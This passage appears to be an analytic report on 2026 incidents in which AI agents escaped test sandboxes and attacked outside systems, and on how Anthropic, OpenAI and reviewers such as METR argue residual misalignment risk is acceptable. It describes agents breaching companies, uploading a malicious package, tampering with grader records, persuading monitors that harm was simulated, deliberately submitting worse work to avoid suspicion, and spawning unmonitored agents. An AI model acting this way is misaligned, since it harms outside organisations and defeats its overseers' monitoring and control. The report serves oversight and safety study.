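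OpenAI took 55 days to understand what its agents could do, counting from 26 May, when they first got onto the internet through the package service. The delay looks short when counted from the later incident at Hugging Face.

Outsiders sometimes detected the activity before the developer did. PyPI's automatic checks removed Mythos 5's package within about an hour, and Hugging Face had announced the break-in to its systems before OpenAI knew of any connection. But developers cannot count on victims to notice. Anthropic had reached two of the three organisations in its July report by the time it published, and neither had detected anything.

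Delays like these also make the damage harder to assess. A company that learns of a stolen password after three months may no longer have the logs that would show who used it.

### Four causes

Anthropic's four intrusions began with a misconfigured environment, and the company believes that none would have happened if the exercises had been properly isolated. Misconfiguration explains the other incidents less well. OpenAI's agents used previously unknown software flaws to escape an environment meant to contain them. The UK AI Security Institute had deliberately switched on internet access, which Anthropic noted in October was the institute's normal practice at the time but no longer is. The agent that wrote to the police had internet access because its task required it.

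A less obvious fault in some environments was that the exercise might have no legitimate solution. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 ExploitGym exercises. These made up 22% of the total but 93% of the exercises that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved exercise was nearly 50 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. Difficulty may not fully explain this, because agents also work longer on hard exercises, and OpenAI found that agents that reasoned more were more likely to join the message board. Two of Anthropic's models likewise looked elsewhere after they had trouble reaching their assigned targets.

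A further cause was that both companies had removed safeguards for the tests. They do this because a model that refuses to attack anything reveals little about how well it could. Each company later checked whether its usual safeguards would have helped:

- Anthropic found that the cyber classifiers on Claude Fable 5 would have blocked all three of the intrusions it had studied in depth, and that the classifier in Claude Code's automatic mode would have blocked two.
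- OpenAI found in preliminary experiments that its production software and instructions could make a model over 100 times less likely to compromise outside infrastructure during ExploitGym. Its automatic reviewer would also have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run it tested.

These results are encouraging, but the companies already knew what they were looking for, and the next incident may look different.

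Nobody was watching the agents live, either. OpenAI's monitoring of written reasoning had focused on internal coding rather than research. The company says its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. An alert would have helped only if the team had acted on it, and the on-call staff did not act on an alert in June.

When Anthropic checked its own monitors, it also found that its newer after-the-fact monitors, which read the model's reasoning, would have missed the Mythos 5 case. The model kept writing that everything around it was simulated, and the monitor accepted this and concluded that nobody was being harmed. Anthropic hid the agent's explanations from the classifier in Claude Code to guard against this kind of persuasion.

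The remaining cause is the conduct of the models themselves, and on this Anthropic changed its mind.

### Why Anthropic revised its first account

In July, Anthropic described its incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. The models had been told they had no internet access, so they believed, "arguably reasonably", that the real systems they found were part of the exercise. By 31 August the company was also blaming the models, and on 9 September it named two faults. These were biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way justifies continuing, and recklessness, a willingness to continue the task even when this could cause harm. Anthropic admitted that it had relied too heavily on what Claude said it believed.

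The change is based mostly on experiments with the Mythos 5 run, which had 1,881 actions. Researchers showed separate copies of the model each piece of evidence from the run on its own, and the copies judged that 79% of the pieces probably came from real systems. During the run, the model clearly identified evidence as real only three times.

That comparison probably exaggerates the bias. The copies had not read the prompt that denied any internet access, and the researchers asked them directly whether the evidence was real, a question the original model often did not raise.

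A more telling experiment restarted the model from the point where it was about to commit to the malicious package, with stronger signs that the internet was real. The model acknowledged that its target might be real in about 88% of replays, up from about 11%. But it still acted outside the sandbox in about 45% of replays, the same as before. If a sincere mistake had caused this behaviour, correcting the mistake should have made the model stop more often.

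When the researchers added a line stating that the system was live on the public internet, the model never uploaded the package by the original route, although in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated way to upload it. When asked whether its actions might do real harm, the model answered yes 13% of the time, but this rose to 27% when it was told that the operators would not read its answer.

Another experiment suggests that the model kept going partly because of the steps it had already taken. A reminder to stay within the assigned systems made it stop immediately in 90% of replays when the reminder was the last thing it read, but in only 40% when it had taken three more steps since.

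The other two models behaved differently. Opus 4.7 knew that it was attacking a real company but assumed that the company was part of the exercise. It went ahead much less often when researchers added hints that nobody had authorised the attack. Anthropic had been somewhat optimistic in July because the internal research model, the newest of the three, had stopped by itself. But when researchers replayed its run, it continued the attack more often than not, so it may have stopped the first time by luck.

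Anthropic still found no sign that any of the models had a goal beyond its exercise or had tried to hide evidence of what it did. This fits the earlier evidence that Claude's reckless actions are shortcuts. The OpenAI case fits this pattern less well, because some agents stopped working on their own exercises and began collecting credentials and access that might be useful to the group. OpenAI's agents also sometimes tampered with their records to fool the automatic grader, though the company found little evidence that they were trying to fool people.

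Both companies suspect that training contributed. OpenAI found cases where training had rewarded an agent for breaking out of its intended limits, and such probing became more common over one of the training runs behind its research model. Anthropic tested the idea by training a model on 80 exercises on which it could cheat. In simulations, that model broke out of its sandbox and attacked outside companies, while Anthropic's ordinary models did not misbehave to the same degree. This shows that rewarding cheating can produce such behaviour, but Anthropic could not find a single root cause for the biased reasoning of Mythos 5.

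### Prevention and detection

| Response | Developer | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Pausing cybersecurity tests | Both | Prevention, while the pause lasts |
| Stronger sandboxes and fewer routes to the internet | Both | Prevention |
| A classifier that blocks escape attempts, ends the task and alerts a person | Anthropic | Both |
| Clear limits in prompts and a check that each exercise is solvable | Anthropic and its outside testers | Prevention |
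| After-the-fact monitoring of most other internal agents | Anthropic | Detection |
| Monitoring of reasoning in training and tests, with staff on call day and night | OpenAI | Detection |
| No live internet access in internal evaluations | Anthropic | Prevention |

OpenAI also shut down the research model and locked away its weights. Under its new procedure, it aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a worrying sign. In the most serious cases, staff should pause the work unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. An hour is much better than nine days, but Mythos 5's package was available on PyPI for about that long. Anthropic's blocking classifier avoids this delay, and it reliably caught the summer's incidents in the company's tests.

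Some of the simplest measures are changes to the prompt. Anthropic now asks testers to write "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access". If someone misconfigures the sandbox, the claim about access becomes false and gives the model a reason to doubt whatever it sees, whereas the instruction still applies.

Anthropic also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. The effort began in April, when the company decided that its exposure was growing faster than its defences, and was not a response to the incidents. Most of the teams had met their goals by early summer. The work strengthened Anthropic's own systems but did not extend to the outside test environments where the intrusions began.

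By the end of August, Anthropic had resumed its cybersecurity tests with the new protections. Because of the October cases, it then turned off live internet access for all internal evaluations until it can confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. The false tip predates the August measures, so it does not show that they failed. But Anthropic did not find the tip until four weeks after announcing those measures, and the task involved was not a cybersecurity test.

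### What the cases mean for ordinary customers

Anthropic considers the behaviour in its four intrusions unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody is telling Claude to carry out a cyberattack. This is reasonable, because a capture-the-flag exercise makes breaking into a computer the goal, so the model only has to mistake which computer is the target. An agent preparing invoices would have to start an attack without being told to, and would usually have to get past safeguards that the tests lacked.

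The argument is weaker for organisations that use Mythos 5 without its cyber safeguards. They do real security work under conditions close to those of the tests, and at the end of August Anthropic was still developing guidance for them to match its rules for testers. Newer models reduce the danger but do not remove it. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after correctly stating that they were in a simulation, so their rate on real systems could be lower.

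For everyone else, the false police tip is more relevant than the break-ins. It involved a small model, an ordinary website and no hacking, and a completed form is not something a cyber classifier is designed to flag. The instructions prohibited several actions but not submitting the form, and a customer writing rules for an agent could easily make a similar omission. A rule that let the agent read pages but required it to ask before sending anything would have covered the form, even if nobody had thought to mention forms.

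Long sessions also need care, because Mythos 5 quickly stopped following a reminder. That result comes from replays of a run that had already gone wrong, and a model might follow its instructions for longer in routine work. Still, a customer would be unwise to rely on a single warning at the start of a ten-hour task.

These failures can also harm organisations that do not use agents. The companies Claude broke into were not taking part in Anthropic's tests, and their own security determined how far the model got.

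## How developers argue that the remaining risk is acceptable

Anthropic and OpenAI kept releasing more capable models after the summer's break-ins, so both must have judged that the risk left over after their safeguards was acceptable. Anthropic has published the most detailed case for that judgement. It wrote the simplest version for Mythos Preview in April 2026.

### The two-part argument

A model can cause serious harm only if it attempts something harmful and the attempt succeeds. Anthropic argued that Mythos Preview was unlikely to make such an attempt, and that monitoring and security would probably catch or contain one. Neither claim has to be certain, because each makes up for some of the other's weaknesses.

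Anthropic assessed a narrow kind of harm. It asked whether the model's actions could greatly increase the chance of a later catastrophe caused by more powerful AI, and gave an increase of 50% or more as an example. An agent that shuts down its colleagues' evaluations does not raise that chance by nearly as much. Anthropic could therefore report a few dozen significant incidents and a very low risk on the same day without contradicting itself.

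For the first part, Anthropic argued by elimination that the model probably had no inclination towards catastrophic harm. Its tests and internal use had revealed none, so if the model had one, either it was hiding it or nobody had yet put it in a situation that would bring it out. Anthropic thought hiding was unlikely because the model is bad at keeping secrets. In one test, researchers gave Claude models a password and told them never to reveal it. No recent model could reliably keep it secret through a long conversation with another AI model that was trying to extract it. An inclination that nobody had triggered was harder to rule out, but Anthropic thought its staff's ordinary work had probably included opportunities for every kind of harm on its list.

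This left Anthropic with moderate confidence, less than it had in earlier models. It had previously relied on the good record of each model's predecessors, but the jump in ability from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview was larger than usual, so that record was weaker evidence.

For the second part, Anthropic expected its after-the-fact monitors to find evidence of blatant misbehaviour in time to undo most of the damage. For damage it could not undo, it had to rely on blocking.

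It then applied both parts to six pathways, or ways in which a model inside the company might prepare the ground for a catastrophe:

- doing safety research badly on purpose, across many tasks;
- sabotaging a few important pieces of safety research;
- hiding weaknesses in code for later models to exploit;
- corrupting the data used to train later models;
- copying its own weights to an outside computer and running there;
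- running a hidden copy of itself on the company's own computers.

For each pathway, Anthropic listed the factors that limit the risk and rated each factor weak or moderate. It rated none of them strong.

### A hidden copy on the company's computers

The last pathway has the weakest defences. Mythos Preview would have to start another copy of itself with fewer safeguards and keep it running unmonitored for more than a few days. Anthropic gave four reasons to think the risk was small:

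| Factor | Rating |
|---|---|
| The model probably would not start such a copy | Weak |
| If it did, it probably would not use the copy to do serious harm | Moderate |
| Monitoring would probably notice | Weak |
| Staff would probably notice the missing computing power | Weak |

The first factor is weak because the model might start a copy of itself without meaning any harm. An agent that has reached a usage limit or lacks a permission could use a second copy to finish its task, which would resemble the workarounds Anthropic had already seen. Anthropic had no evidence that the model would then use the copy for anything worse, so it rated the factor about later use of the copy as moderate.

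Monitoring helps less here than elsewhere because successfully launching even one copy of the model could have serious consequences. A copy that ran for months would have to evade each new safeguard as Anthropic added it, and Anthropic doubted that the model could stay hidden for so long. But the copy could do some damage quickly, such as by stealing the model's weights or tampering with the filter that determines which of the monitors' flags reach a researcher. Many employees would have reason to investigate unexplained use of computing power because AI chips are so valuable.

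The only factor Anthropic rated above weak concerns the model's intentions. If the company has misjudged those, it is left with safeguards it rated weak. It is better protected against weaknesses hidden in code, where it rated the model's lack of inclination to plant them, monitoring and ordinary network security all as moderate.

A later accident came fairly close to this pathway. According to Zvi, Anthropic disclosed in August that an employee whose AI use was not monitored had given an agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources. The task involved starting more agents, which ran with no permission checks or monitoring because of some old instructions. Staff noticed only because the agent deleted other people's jobs, apparently by accident. The agents had no evident bad purpose, which fits Anthropic's moderate rating, but an agent that deleted nothing might have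 kept running.

### Would a model that attacks do so more than once?

Much of the argument about detection depends on Anthropic's expectation that Mythos Preview would probably attack more than once if it ever attacked at all. Repeated attacks would give the monitors several chances to catch it.

Its calculation treats each decision as independent. A model with n good opportunities attacks at each one with probability p, and a single attack is most likely when p = 1/n. The chance of exactly one attack is then

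(1 − 1/n)^(n − 1)

which falls towards 1/e, or about 37%, as n grows. Anthropic concluded that even at this rate, the model would more likely than not attack either never or at least twice. (Its footnote prints the formula above as the chance of "never or at least twice", which is really one minus that amount. The 63% it gives is correct.)

However, "never or at least twice" is a weaker claim than the one Anthropic needs, because a model that never attacks gives the monitors nothing to catch. These are the figures at p = 1/n:

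| Opportunities | No attack | Exactly one | Two or more | Chance that a model which attacks does so only once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 30% | 44% | 26% | 63% |
| 10 | 35% | 39% | 26% | 59% |
| 100 | 37% | 37% | 26% | 58% |

To be more likely to attack repeatedly than just once, a model must be inclined to attack more often than this. If it has many opportunities, the expected number of attacks, n × p, must be above about 1.26. For a 90% chance that a model that attacks once will attack again, n × p must be about 3.6. With 10,000 good opportunities, a model would reach the first level by attacking at about one in 8,000 of them, and the second by attacking at about one in 2,800.

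Those are low rates, so the claim is reasonable for a model in heavy use with even a slight inclination to attack, but it fails for a model that attacks extremely rarely. If the expected number of attacks is 0.1, the model has a 90% chance of never attacking, but if it does attack, there is about a 95% chance that it attacks only once.

The calculation also assumes that attacks are independent of one another, which may not be true. A model might attack only at its best opportunity, or stop after one success because it has achieved its goal. Anthropic made an exception for attacks that change the model's weights or instructions to discourage later attacks. A monitor may also miss repeated attacks for the same reason. If it always catches 70% of attack methods and never catches the other 30%, a model that keeps using one method has a 30% chance of never being caught, however often it attacks.

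To test whether Mythos Preview can recognize when it would go unnoticed, researchers gave it secret side tasks and told it to attempt only those it was confident of completing undetected. With the most effective instructions, it attempted only one task in the main test and went unnoticed in about 35% of its attempts, a much higher success rate than usual. But the same instructions lowered its success rate in a second test, so the first result may have been luck.

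Relying on repeated attempts to expose a model works best when the damage is reversible. If a monitor catches a tenth of all attempts, a model that keeps trying will succeed nine times on average before it is first caught. Anthropic can accept this if it can then find and remove the flaws those nine attempts introduced. It argued that catching even a low percentage of attempts would probably be enough to prevent most sabotage of safety research. The same monitor would be of little use against the theft of a model's weights, because one successful attempt is enough.

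### How the rating changed from "very low" to "low"

Anthropic has rated the risk from misalignment since 2025. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) assessed the company's models as of that summer. They called it a "risk report" rather than a "safety case" because they were describing the existing level of risk and did not claim to have met a level fixed in advance. Later reports have kept this approach, so readers can't check the rating against a limit.

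The first full report followed in February 2026. In it, Anthropic separately rated four dangers: sabotage by AI models, very fast automated research, known types of chemical and biological weapons, and new types of those weapons. The April update on Mythos Preview covered only misalignment, which the February report had treated under sabotage.

| Date | Main models | Rating for misalignment |
|---|---|---|
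| October 2025 (pilot) | Claude Opus 4 | Very low, but not completely negligible |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Very low but not negligible |
| April 2026 | Mythos Preview | Very low, but higher than for previous models |
| August 2026 | Mythos 5 and an internal model | Low |
| September 2026 | Mythos 5.1 | Low |

In its April wording, Anthropic acknowledged an increase in risk without changing the category. By August, it had changed the category to "low." According to Zvi, the company still thought its reasoning supported "very low" but chose the higher rating because the summer's incidents had made it less sure of that reasoning. This correction was sensible, but the rating now depends partly on a general sense of doubt, which nobody outside the company can recalculate.

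Zvi would be inclined to call the risk medium, and does not think that Anthropic has strictly defined any of these terms. Anthropic rates the risk from misalignment only in words, but for new biological weapons the August report gives numerical estimates of a catastrophe, ranging from about 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 50 per decade. The highest estimate is 400 times the lowest, but readers can at least dispute the figures.

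Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that, despite the new rating, the company was not slowing development broadly, though it would keep its strongest internal model to itself. In November, according to Zvi's review of Mythos 5.2, Anthropic still considered the risk from misalignment low.

### The August report's chain of claims

By August, the two-part argument had become a chain of eight claims. The first is that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong covert abilities, which would let them plan and carry out harmful actions without leaving evidence for the company to find.

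Anthropic then considers three kinds of misalignment. Known misalignment is what it has already seen, such as reckless shortcuts. Pervasive misalignment would be severe and affect many kinds of task, but nobody has noticed it yet. Context-dependent misalignment would also be severe and unnoticed, but would appear only in circumstances rare enough for testing to miss. For each kind, Anthropic multiplies the chance that it exists by the expected harm and by the share of the harm that safeguards fail to prevent:

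| Kind of misalignment | Chance that it exists | Expected harm if it does | Share of harm not prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | High | Low | Low |
| Unknown, pervasive | Very low | Not rated | Somewhat low |
| Unknown, context-dependent | Low when combined with expected harm | See previous column | Low |

The known kind certainly exists, so developers have to argue that it does little catastrophic harm. Anthropic published this claim before it had reviewed the records of Mythos 5's unsanctioned actions in the British government's test. It acknowledged the gap, but those records were among the most relevant evidence.

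How developers argue that safeguards would prevent most of the harm depends on where the harm occurs and whether the company can undo it.

For reversible harm from internal use, Anthropic argues that a model that tried to do harm would probably try many times, that many of the attempts would fall within monitored work, that the monitors would flag at least one, and that staff would then limit the damage. All four steps have to hold. If each had an independent 90% chance of holding, all four would hold about 66% of the time. Anthropic leaves deliberately poor work out of this argument because it is hard to tell from honest failure. It argues separately that poor work alone is unlikely to cause a catastrophe, and that staff might notice it.

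Developers need a different argument for irreversible harm, because detecting it later cannot undo it. Anthropic expects such harm to come mainly from a model that copies its weights to outside computers or runs a hidden copy inside the company. It argues that it would probably notice and stop either one before serious harm followed. Zvi was not convinced that the company could reliably stop a future model from escaping, and saw no reason to presume that an escape by its strongest model would do little damage. In April, Anthropic had rated its security against a model stealing its own weights as weak. It relied more on the view that Mythos Preview probably could not cause major or irreversible harm even if it escaped, found computing power and kept itself running outside. That view becomes harder to defend as models become more capable.

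For external use, Anthropic argues that customers use its models less than its own staff do, and more conservatively. This may well be true of the average customer. But Anthropic sees much less of what happens on customers' systems than on its own, so it is less likely to find the exceptions.

The August report includes two risk pathways from use outside Anthropic, in which a model undermines research at another AI developer or decisions in a major government. Both were in the February report, but Anthropic left them out in April because Mythos Preview was available to only a few organisations. Restricting access reduced the opportunities for harm, but it did not remove the first pathway altogether, because the launch partners included Google and Microsoft, which develop advanced AI themselves. The April rating of "very low" describes the risk from the model's work inside Anthropic, so it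 is not an estimate of the risk to a partner's own systems.

Anthropic's argument covers eight pathways, which the company considers a sufficient list. It also sees little risk that someone will deliberately make a model misaligned, for instance by planting corrupted training data. Zvi objects that Anthropic both chose the pathways and prepared the defences, so good defences against those eight are little evidence about dangers that nobody listed. The Hugging Face incident supports his objection, because none of the eight pathways describes it well. OpenAI's agents broke into another company and tampered with a research cluster while trying to pass a test.

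A deeper problem is that many of the claims depend on the first one. Anthropic acknowledges that if its models did have strong covert abilities, many of its other claims would fail too. Suppose there is a 95% chance that they do not, in which case dangerous misalignment has a 1% chance of existing and safeguards miss 10% of the harm. Suppose that otherwise the figures are 10% and 90%. The share of the possible harm to expect is then

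0.95 × 0.01 × 0.1 + 0.05 × 0.1 × 0.9 ≈ 0.0055

or more than five times the 0.001 that the favourable case gives by itself. Over 80% of the total comes from the 5% chance that the first claim is wrong. These figures are invented, but they show why better evidence for that claim would be worth more than another safeguard that depends on it.

### Small risk, outweighed risk and added risk

Besides arguing that the risk is small, Anthropic argues that the benefits of its work outweigh the risk and that its models add little to the risk from other developers. These justifications are separate, because a large risk can be worth taking and a company can add little to a risk that is already unacceptable.

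In February, Anthropic concluded that its development and release of models passed "a societal cost-benefit test". It said that being one of the leading AI companies lets it develop safety practices that competitors copy, advise governments with more authority, and direct its models towards uses such as medical research. Its examples included discounts of 70–75% for non-profit organisations and the use of its research tools by more than 10,000 scientists in the previous 28 days.

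Anthropic did not estimate how much good the activities in these examples do, or how much of it would happen without the company. It also did not compare that good with the expected harm in a common unit. Its verdict therefore depended on the risk being small, since almost any real benefit outweighs a negligible risk. Anthropic acknowledged that its argument might have to rely more on the section on benefits if the risks rose.

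By August Anthropic had raised its rating. Zvi reports that the new section on benefits mentions Project Glasswing, the company's support for some safety laws, and its refusal to allow certain military and surveillance uses. Anthropic again concluded that the benefits outweighed the risks. Zvi gives the company some credit for these efforts but points out that it can't be objective about whether it should exist. The people who would bear the harm had no part in the decision, although many of them may share the benefits.

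The argument about other developers compares marginal risk with absolute risk. Marginal risk is what Anthropic's models add to the risk that other companies already create. Absolute risk, as Anthropic defines it, is what the world would face if every developer had similar models and practices. The difference matters because many small risks can add up to a large one. If ten developers each create an independent 1% chance of catastrophe, each can say that the others create most of the risk, but the combined chance is nearly 10%.

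Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) explains why the company now looks at both. Its previous policy committed it to keeping the absolute risk from its models acceptable, whatever its competitors did. Anthropic dropped that commitment because it thought that if one careful developer paused while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one could no longer do useful safety research. It said this had not yet happened but looked likely enough to prepare for.

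This argument has some merit, since a pause by one company does not stop the others. But every developer can use the same reasoning about its rivals, and if they all do, nobody slows down. Anthropic's own progress also helps its competitors advance. According to Zvi, the August report says that competitors train their models on Claude's output, use Claude in their own research, and attract investment because Anthropic has shown what is possible. In February, Anthropic had called these effects difficult to analyse and treated them as a caveat to its ratings. A measure of marginal risk that counts only what Claude itself might do leaves out these effects.

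Anthropic does not currently need this justification for misalignment. In April, it said that its "very low" rating applied to both the marginal and the absolute risk. The justification would become important if the absolute risk rose too high for the company to call low.

### How OpenAI and Google DeepMind put it

OpenAI and Google DeepMind first assess what a model can do. If it reaches a set capability level, they ask whether its safeguards are good enough. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model with "High" capability in a field such as cybersecurity needs safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk of severe harm before the company can release it. OpenAI's system cards list the fields in which it treats a model as High and the safeguards it has applied.

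The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework uses "critical capability levels", one of which concerns misalignment. A model reaches that level when the company can no longer rule out, without further safeguards, that the model could significantly undermine human control.

Whether a model is below a capability level such as Google DeepMind's depends on its abilities, while Anthropic's "low" describes the harm to expect given the model's behaviour and the safeguards. A model could be above Google DeepMind's level and still pose a low risk in Anthropic's sense if the safeguards were good, so readers can't rank the three companies by these phrases.

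OpenAI's 2025 framework also allows the company to relax its own requirements if another developer releases a highly capable system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first conclude that this would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change publicly and remain more protective than the other developer. These conditions limit how far OpenAI can follow competitors in lowering safeguards, but OpenAI itself decides whether it has met them.

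### Can an assessment find a model that hides its goals?

All of Anthropic's ratings rely heavily on its alignment assessments, the tests and audits of how a model tends to behave. Redwood Research objects that current assessments are weak evidence that a model isn't coherently misaligned, that is, consistently pursuing a bad goal in most of what it does. A misaligned model of this kind would have a reason to behave well whenever it suspected a test, and if it would pass almost as often as an aligned model, a pass is little evidence of which kind a model is.

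Suppose that before testing there is a 5% chance that a model is coherently misaligned, and that an aligned model always passes. If a misaligned model would pass 90% of the time, a pass lowers the chance only to about 4.5%. If it would pass 10% of the time, a pass lowers the chance to about 0.5%. The disagreement is therefore mostly about how well a misaligned model could hide its misalignment during testing.

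Anthropic takes nearly the opposite view from Redwood. It considers its audits more informative about coherent misalignment than about context-dependent misalignment, because a model that is misaligned in most situations has more chances to reveal it. The strongest evidence for this is that Mythos Preview was poor at keeping secrets. It could not reliably protect a password, and monitors caught most of its secret side tasks even when it tried to avoid detection.

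Anthropic has also tested its audits on models it had deliberately made misaligned. In one exercise, an automated auditor identified 7 of 10 planted quirks without human help. In another, a person working with an auditing agent identified all three models trained to undermine the company and flagged neither of the two harmless ones. But those three had not been trained to hide this, and Anthropic made an extensive effort to hide the bad trait in only one of its major exercises. The models were also much less capable than Mythos Preview.

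In the most recent exercise, Anthropic trained a model to put flaws into code only after it had worked through several sessions that shared a memory file. The audit missed this behavior because it did not include that situation. Anthropic's monitoring did detect the flaws, and a separate check flagged the data used to train the model. This supports the two-part argument, since monitoring caught what the audit missed, but it also shows the risk of relying on the audit alone.

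The best reply to Redwood is that Anthropic also relies on evidence from outside tests. Its staff used Mythos Preview for real work for weeks, and a model that behaves well only in tests should misbehave there. To stay hidden, it would have to pass up real opportunities and keep its plans out of its written reasoning across a very large number of sessions. A model that can't keep a password secret is unlikely to manage that. If it did, it would cause no harm while it behaved well, although it might be waiting to misbehave later.

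This is a good reply for a model with the abilities Anthropic measured in April, but it has limits. Anthropic concedes that a model might decide that getting caught was too risky and do nothing noticeable for many months. In one test of its research ability, Mythos Preview had several answers that were unfairly good, and it deliberately submitted one with a lower score to seem less suspicious. Real use is also informative only if someone notices what happens in it. Zvi points to the 141,006 evaluation runs that Anthropic reviewed only after OpenAI's announcement, and asks whether the company would notice.

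Anthropic has described an experiment that would address the objection more directly. Researchers would train a secret goal into a model and measure how well the model hid it during realistic work. Existing tests instead put the secret in the model's instructions, which may make it harder to keep and so understate the model's ability to hide things. Anthropic had not run this experiment on Mythos Preview when it published its April rating.

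## Who checks the developer's judgement

For Mythos Preview, Anthropic designed most of the tests, rated the risk and decided who could use the model. OpenAI and Google DeepMind also make these decisions themselves. Outsiders can check a decision only as far as they can see the evidence, and most can't change the decision.

The reviewers with the easiest access work for the developer. Bowman and colleagues published their pilot report with a review by two other Anthropic employees, and in April 2026 Anthropic gave its internal Stress-Testing Team the full text of the update on Mythos Preview. The August report also includes a review by Claude, the model family whose risk it assesses. These reviews may catch mistakes, but Anthropic decides how to respond.

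The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tests models itself and publishes its findings, but it cannot block a release. On 4 August it reported Mythos 5's unsanctioned actions, and on 23 October it published another report alongside Anthropic's assessment.

### METR's reviews

METR, the non-profit organisation whose staff member attacked Anthropic's monitors in March, has reviewed Anthropic's risk reports since 2025.

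| Published | Subject | What METR could use | Main reservation |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | Full report, internal documents, staff interviews | The models might reason about bad goals without writing it down |
| March 2026 | Sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 | Full report, answers to over two dozen questions | Alignment tests might miss misbehaviour |
| May 2026 | Automated research, February report | Internal supplement, material from the March review | The report's evidence was inadequate |
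| October 2026 | Misalignment, August report | Internal version of the report only | Methodology |
| November 2026 | Automated research, August report | Private version of the report, extensive internal data | Models may have crossed a warning threshold |

METR agreed each time that the risk was low or very low. Its reservations are more informative than its agreement because they concern the evidence behind the rating.

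The first review led Anthropic to change its report before publication. An earlier draft of METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) listed 17 minor and 6 significant issues. Anthropic dealt with many of them, so the final version lists 9 minor and 3 significant issues, some of which are new.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) most strongly doubted the company's claim that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from Anthropic's tests. METR marked its own view as "uncertain". It expected the model to recognise artificial scenarios and knew of minor misbehaviour that the alignment assessment had missed, so it suspected that the assessment had missed more.

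Anthropic also told METR privately that its tests of secret side tasks had methodological problems, and that Opus 4.6 was probably less stealthy than the published score suggested. This made METR slightly less worried about the model's stealth, but slightly more worried about undiscovered errors in the other experiments.

METR also wanted Anthropic to state its argument's assumption that no other major AI developer was using Claude on a large scale. Less than four weeks later, Google and Microsoft were among the launch partners for Mythos Preview. Their access was for security work and may not count as large-scale use, but if Anthropic had stated the assumption, it would have had to address whether it still held.

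METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) made the strongest criticism. Anthropic had relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees to conclude that Opus 4.6 could not automate AI research. The key question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. The lowest possible answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. The result would have been the same whether all 16 people put the chance at 40% or at 1%.

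Five of the 16 participants at first gave a different answer. Anthropic went back to them, and four then chose the lowest option. The fifth never answered the question directly, but Anthropic still wrote that no participant believed the model met the threshold. METR expected the company to correct this statement.

METR would probably have disagreed with the "very low" rating based only on the report's original evidence. It agreed because of its own tests, and because nobody had credibly reported Opus 4.6 automating a dangerous field of research during months of public use. In March, METR was also more confident because several weeks of public use had passed without a major incident. Evidence from public use exists only after a release, so METR could not have given the same assurance beforehand.

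METR's *Updates* also list evaluations it carried out before release, including those of GPT-5.6 Sol in June and Claude Opus 5.5 in September. These come early enough to influence the release decision, but the developer still makes it.

The section of the August report most relevant to reckless agents received less scrutiny than the one on automated research. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the internal version of the report for their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, which they called relatively lightweight. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) summarised their review as questioning the methodology but affirming that the risk was low.

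For automated research, METR had far more internal data. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of 15 July was low, but said they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. This disagreement is more serious than one over the word "low" would be, because an early warning helps only if the company recognises it in time.

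### What redaction keeps from the public

Anthropic removed five passages from the public version of the Opus 4.6 report. METR read them all and concluded that publishing them would have harmed the company without telling the public much more about the risk, although it thought Anthropic could have released some information from one of them. The redacted text had little influence on METR's conclusions.

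By November, much more was missing. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) omits most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, which Anthropic redacted to avoid helping other AI developers. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, along with a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know roughly what is missing but have to trust METR's interpretation of it, and METR warned that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations.

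METR's right to publish has grown stronger. Anthropic could have vetoed the reviews published in May and October, but it didn't veto or redact them. For the November reviews, METR had the right to disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether METR's findings depended on the redactions.

In an earlier project, METR tested the most capable internal models of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, with access to their unedited reasoning. It concluded in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) that agents inside these companies could plausibly start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but could not yet make it hard to shut down. This supports Anthropic's view in April that its defences against a hidden copy of the model were mostly weak.

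None of the four companies had the right to approve the final text, but each could have withdrawn from the project without METR disclosing it, so the public would not know if a fifth company had joined and then left because of a bad result. METR also admitted that it needed good relations with the companies, and that it had left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment.

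Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is not a meaningful check because it has too few staff and Anthropic can revoke whatever authority it grants them. He also considers METR too close to the company. METR says that some of its employees have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those companies' staff. Gyges thinks METR would probably have to step aside if the rules for financial auditors applied to it.

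He is right about authority. The objection about staff may weaken with time, since METR announced in August that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. METR has published criticism of Anthropic and found flaws Anthropic had missed, which is some evidence of independence. But because METR has agreed with every overall rating so far, outsiders cannot tell how it would handle a serious disagreement, or how Anthropic would respond.

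### Evaluators inside the company

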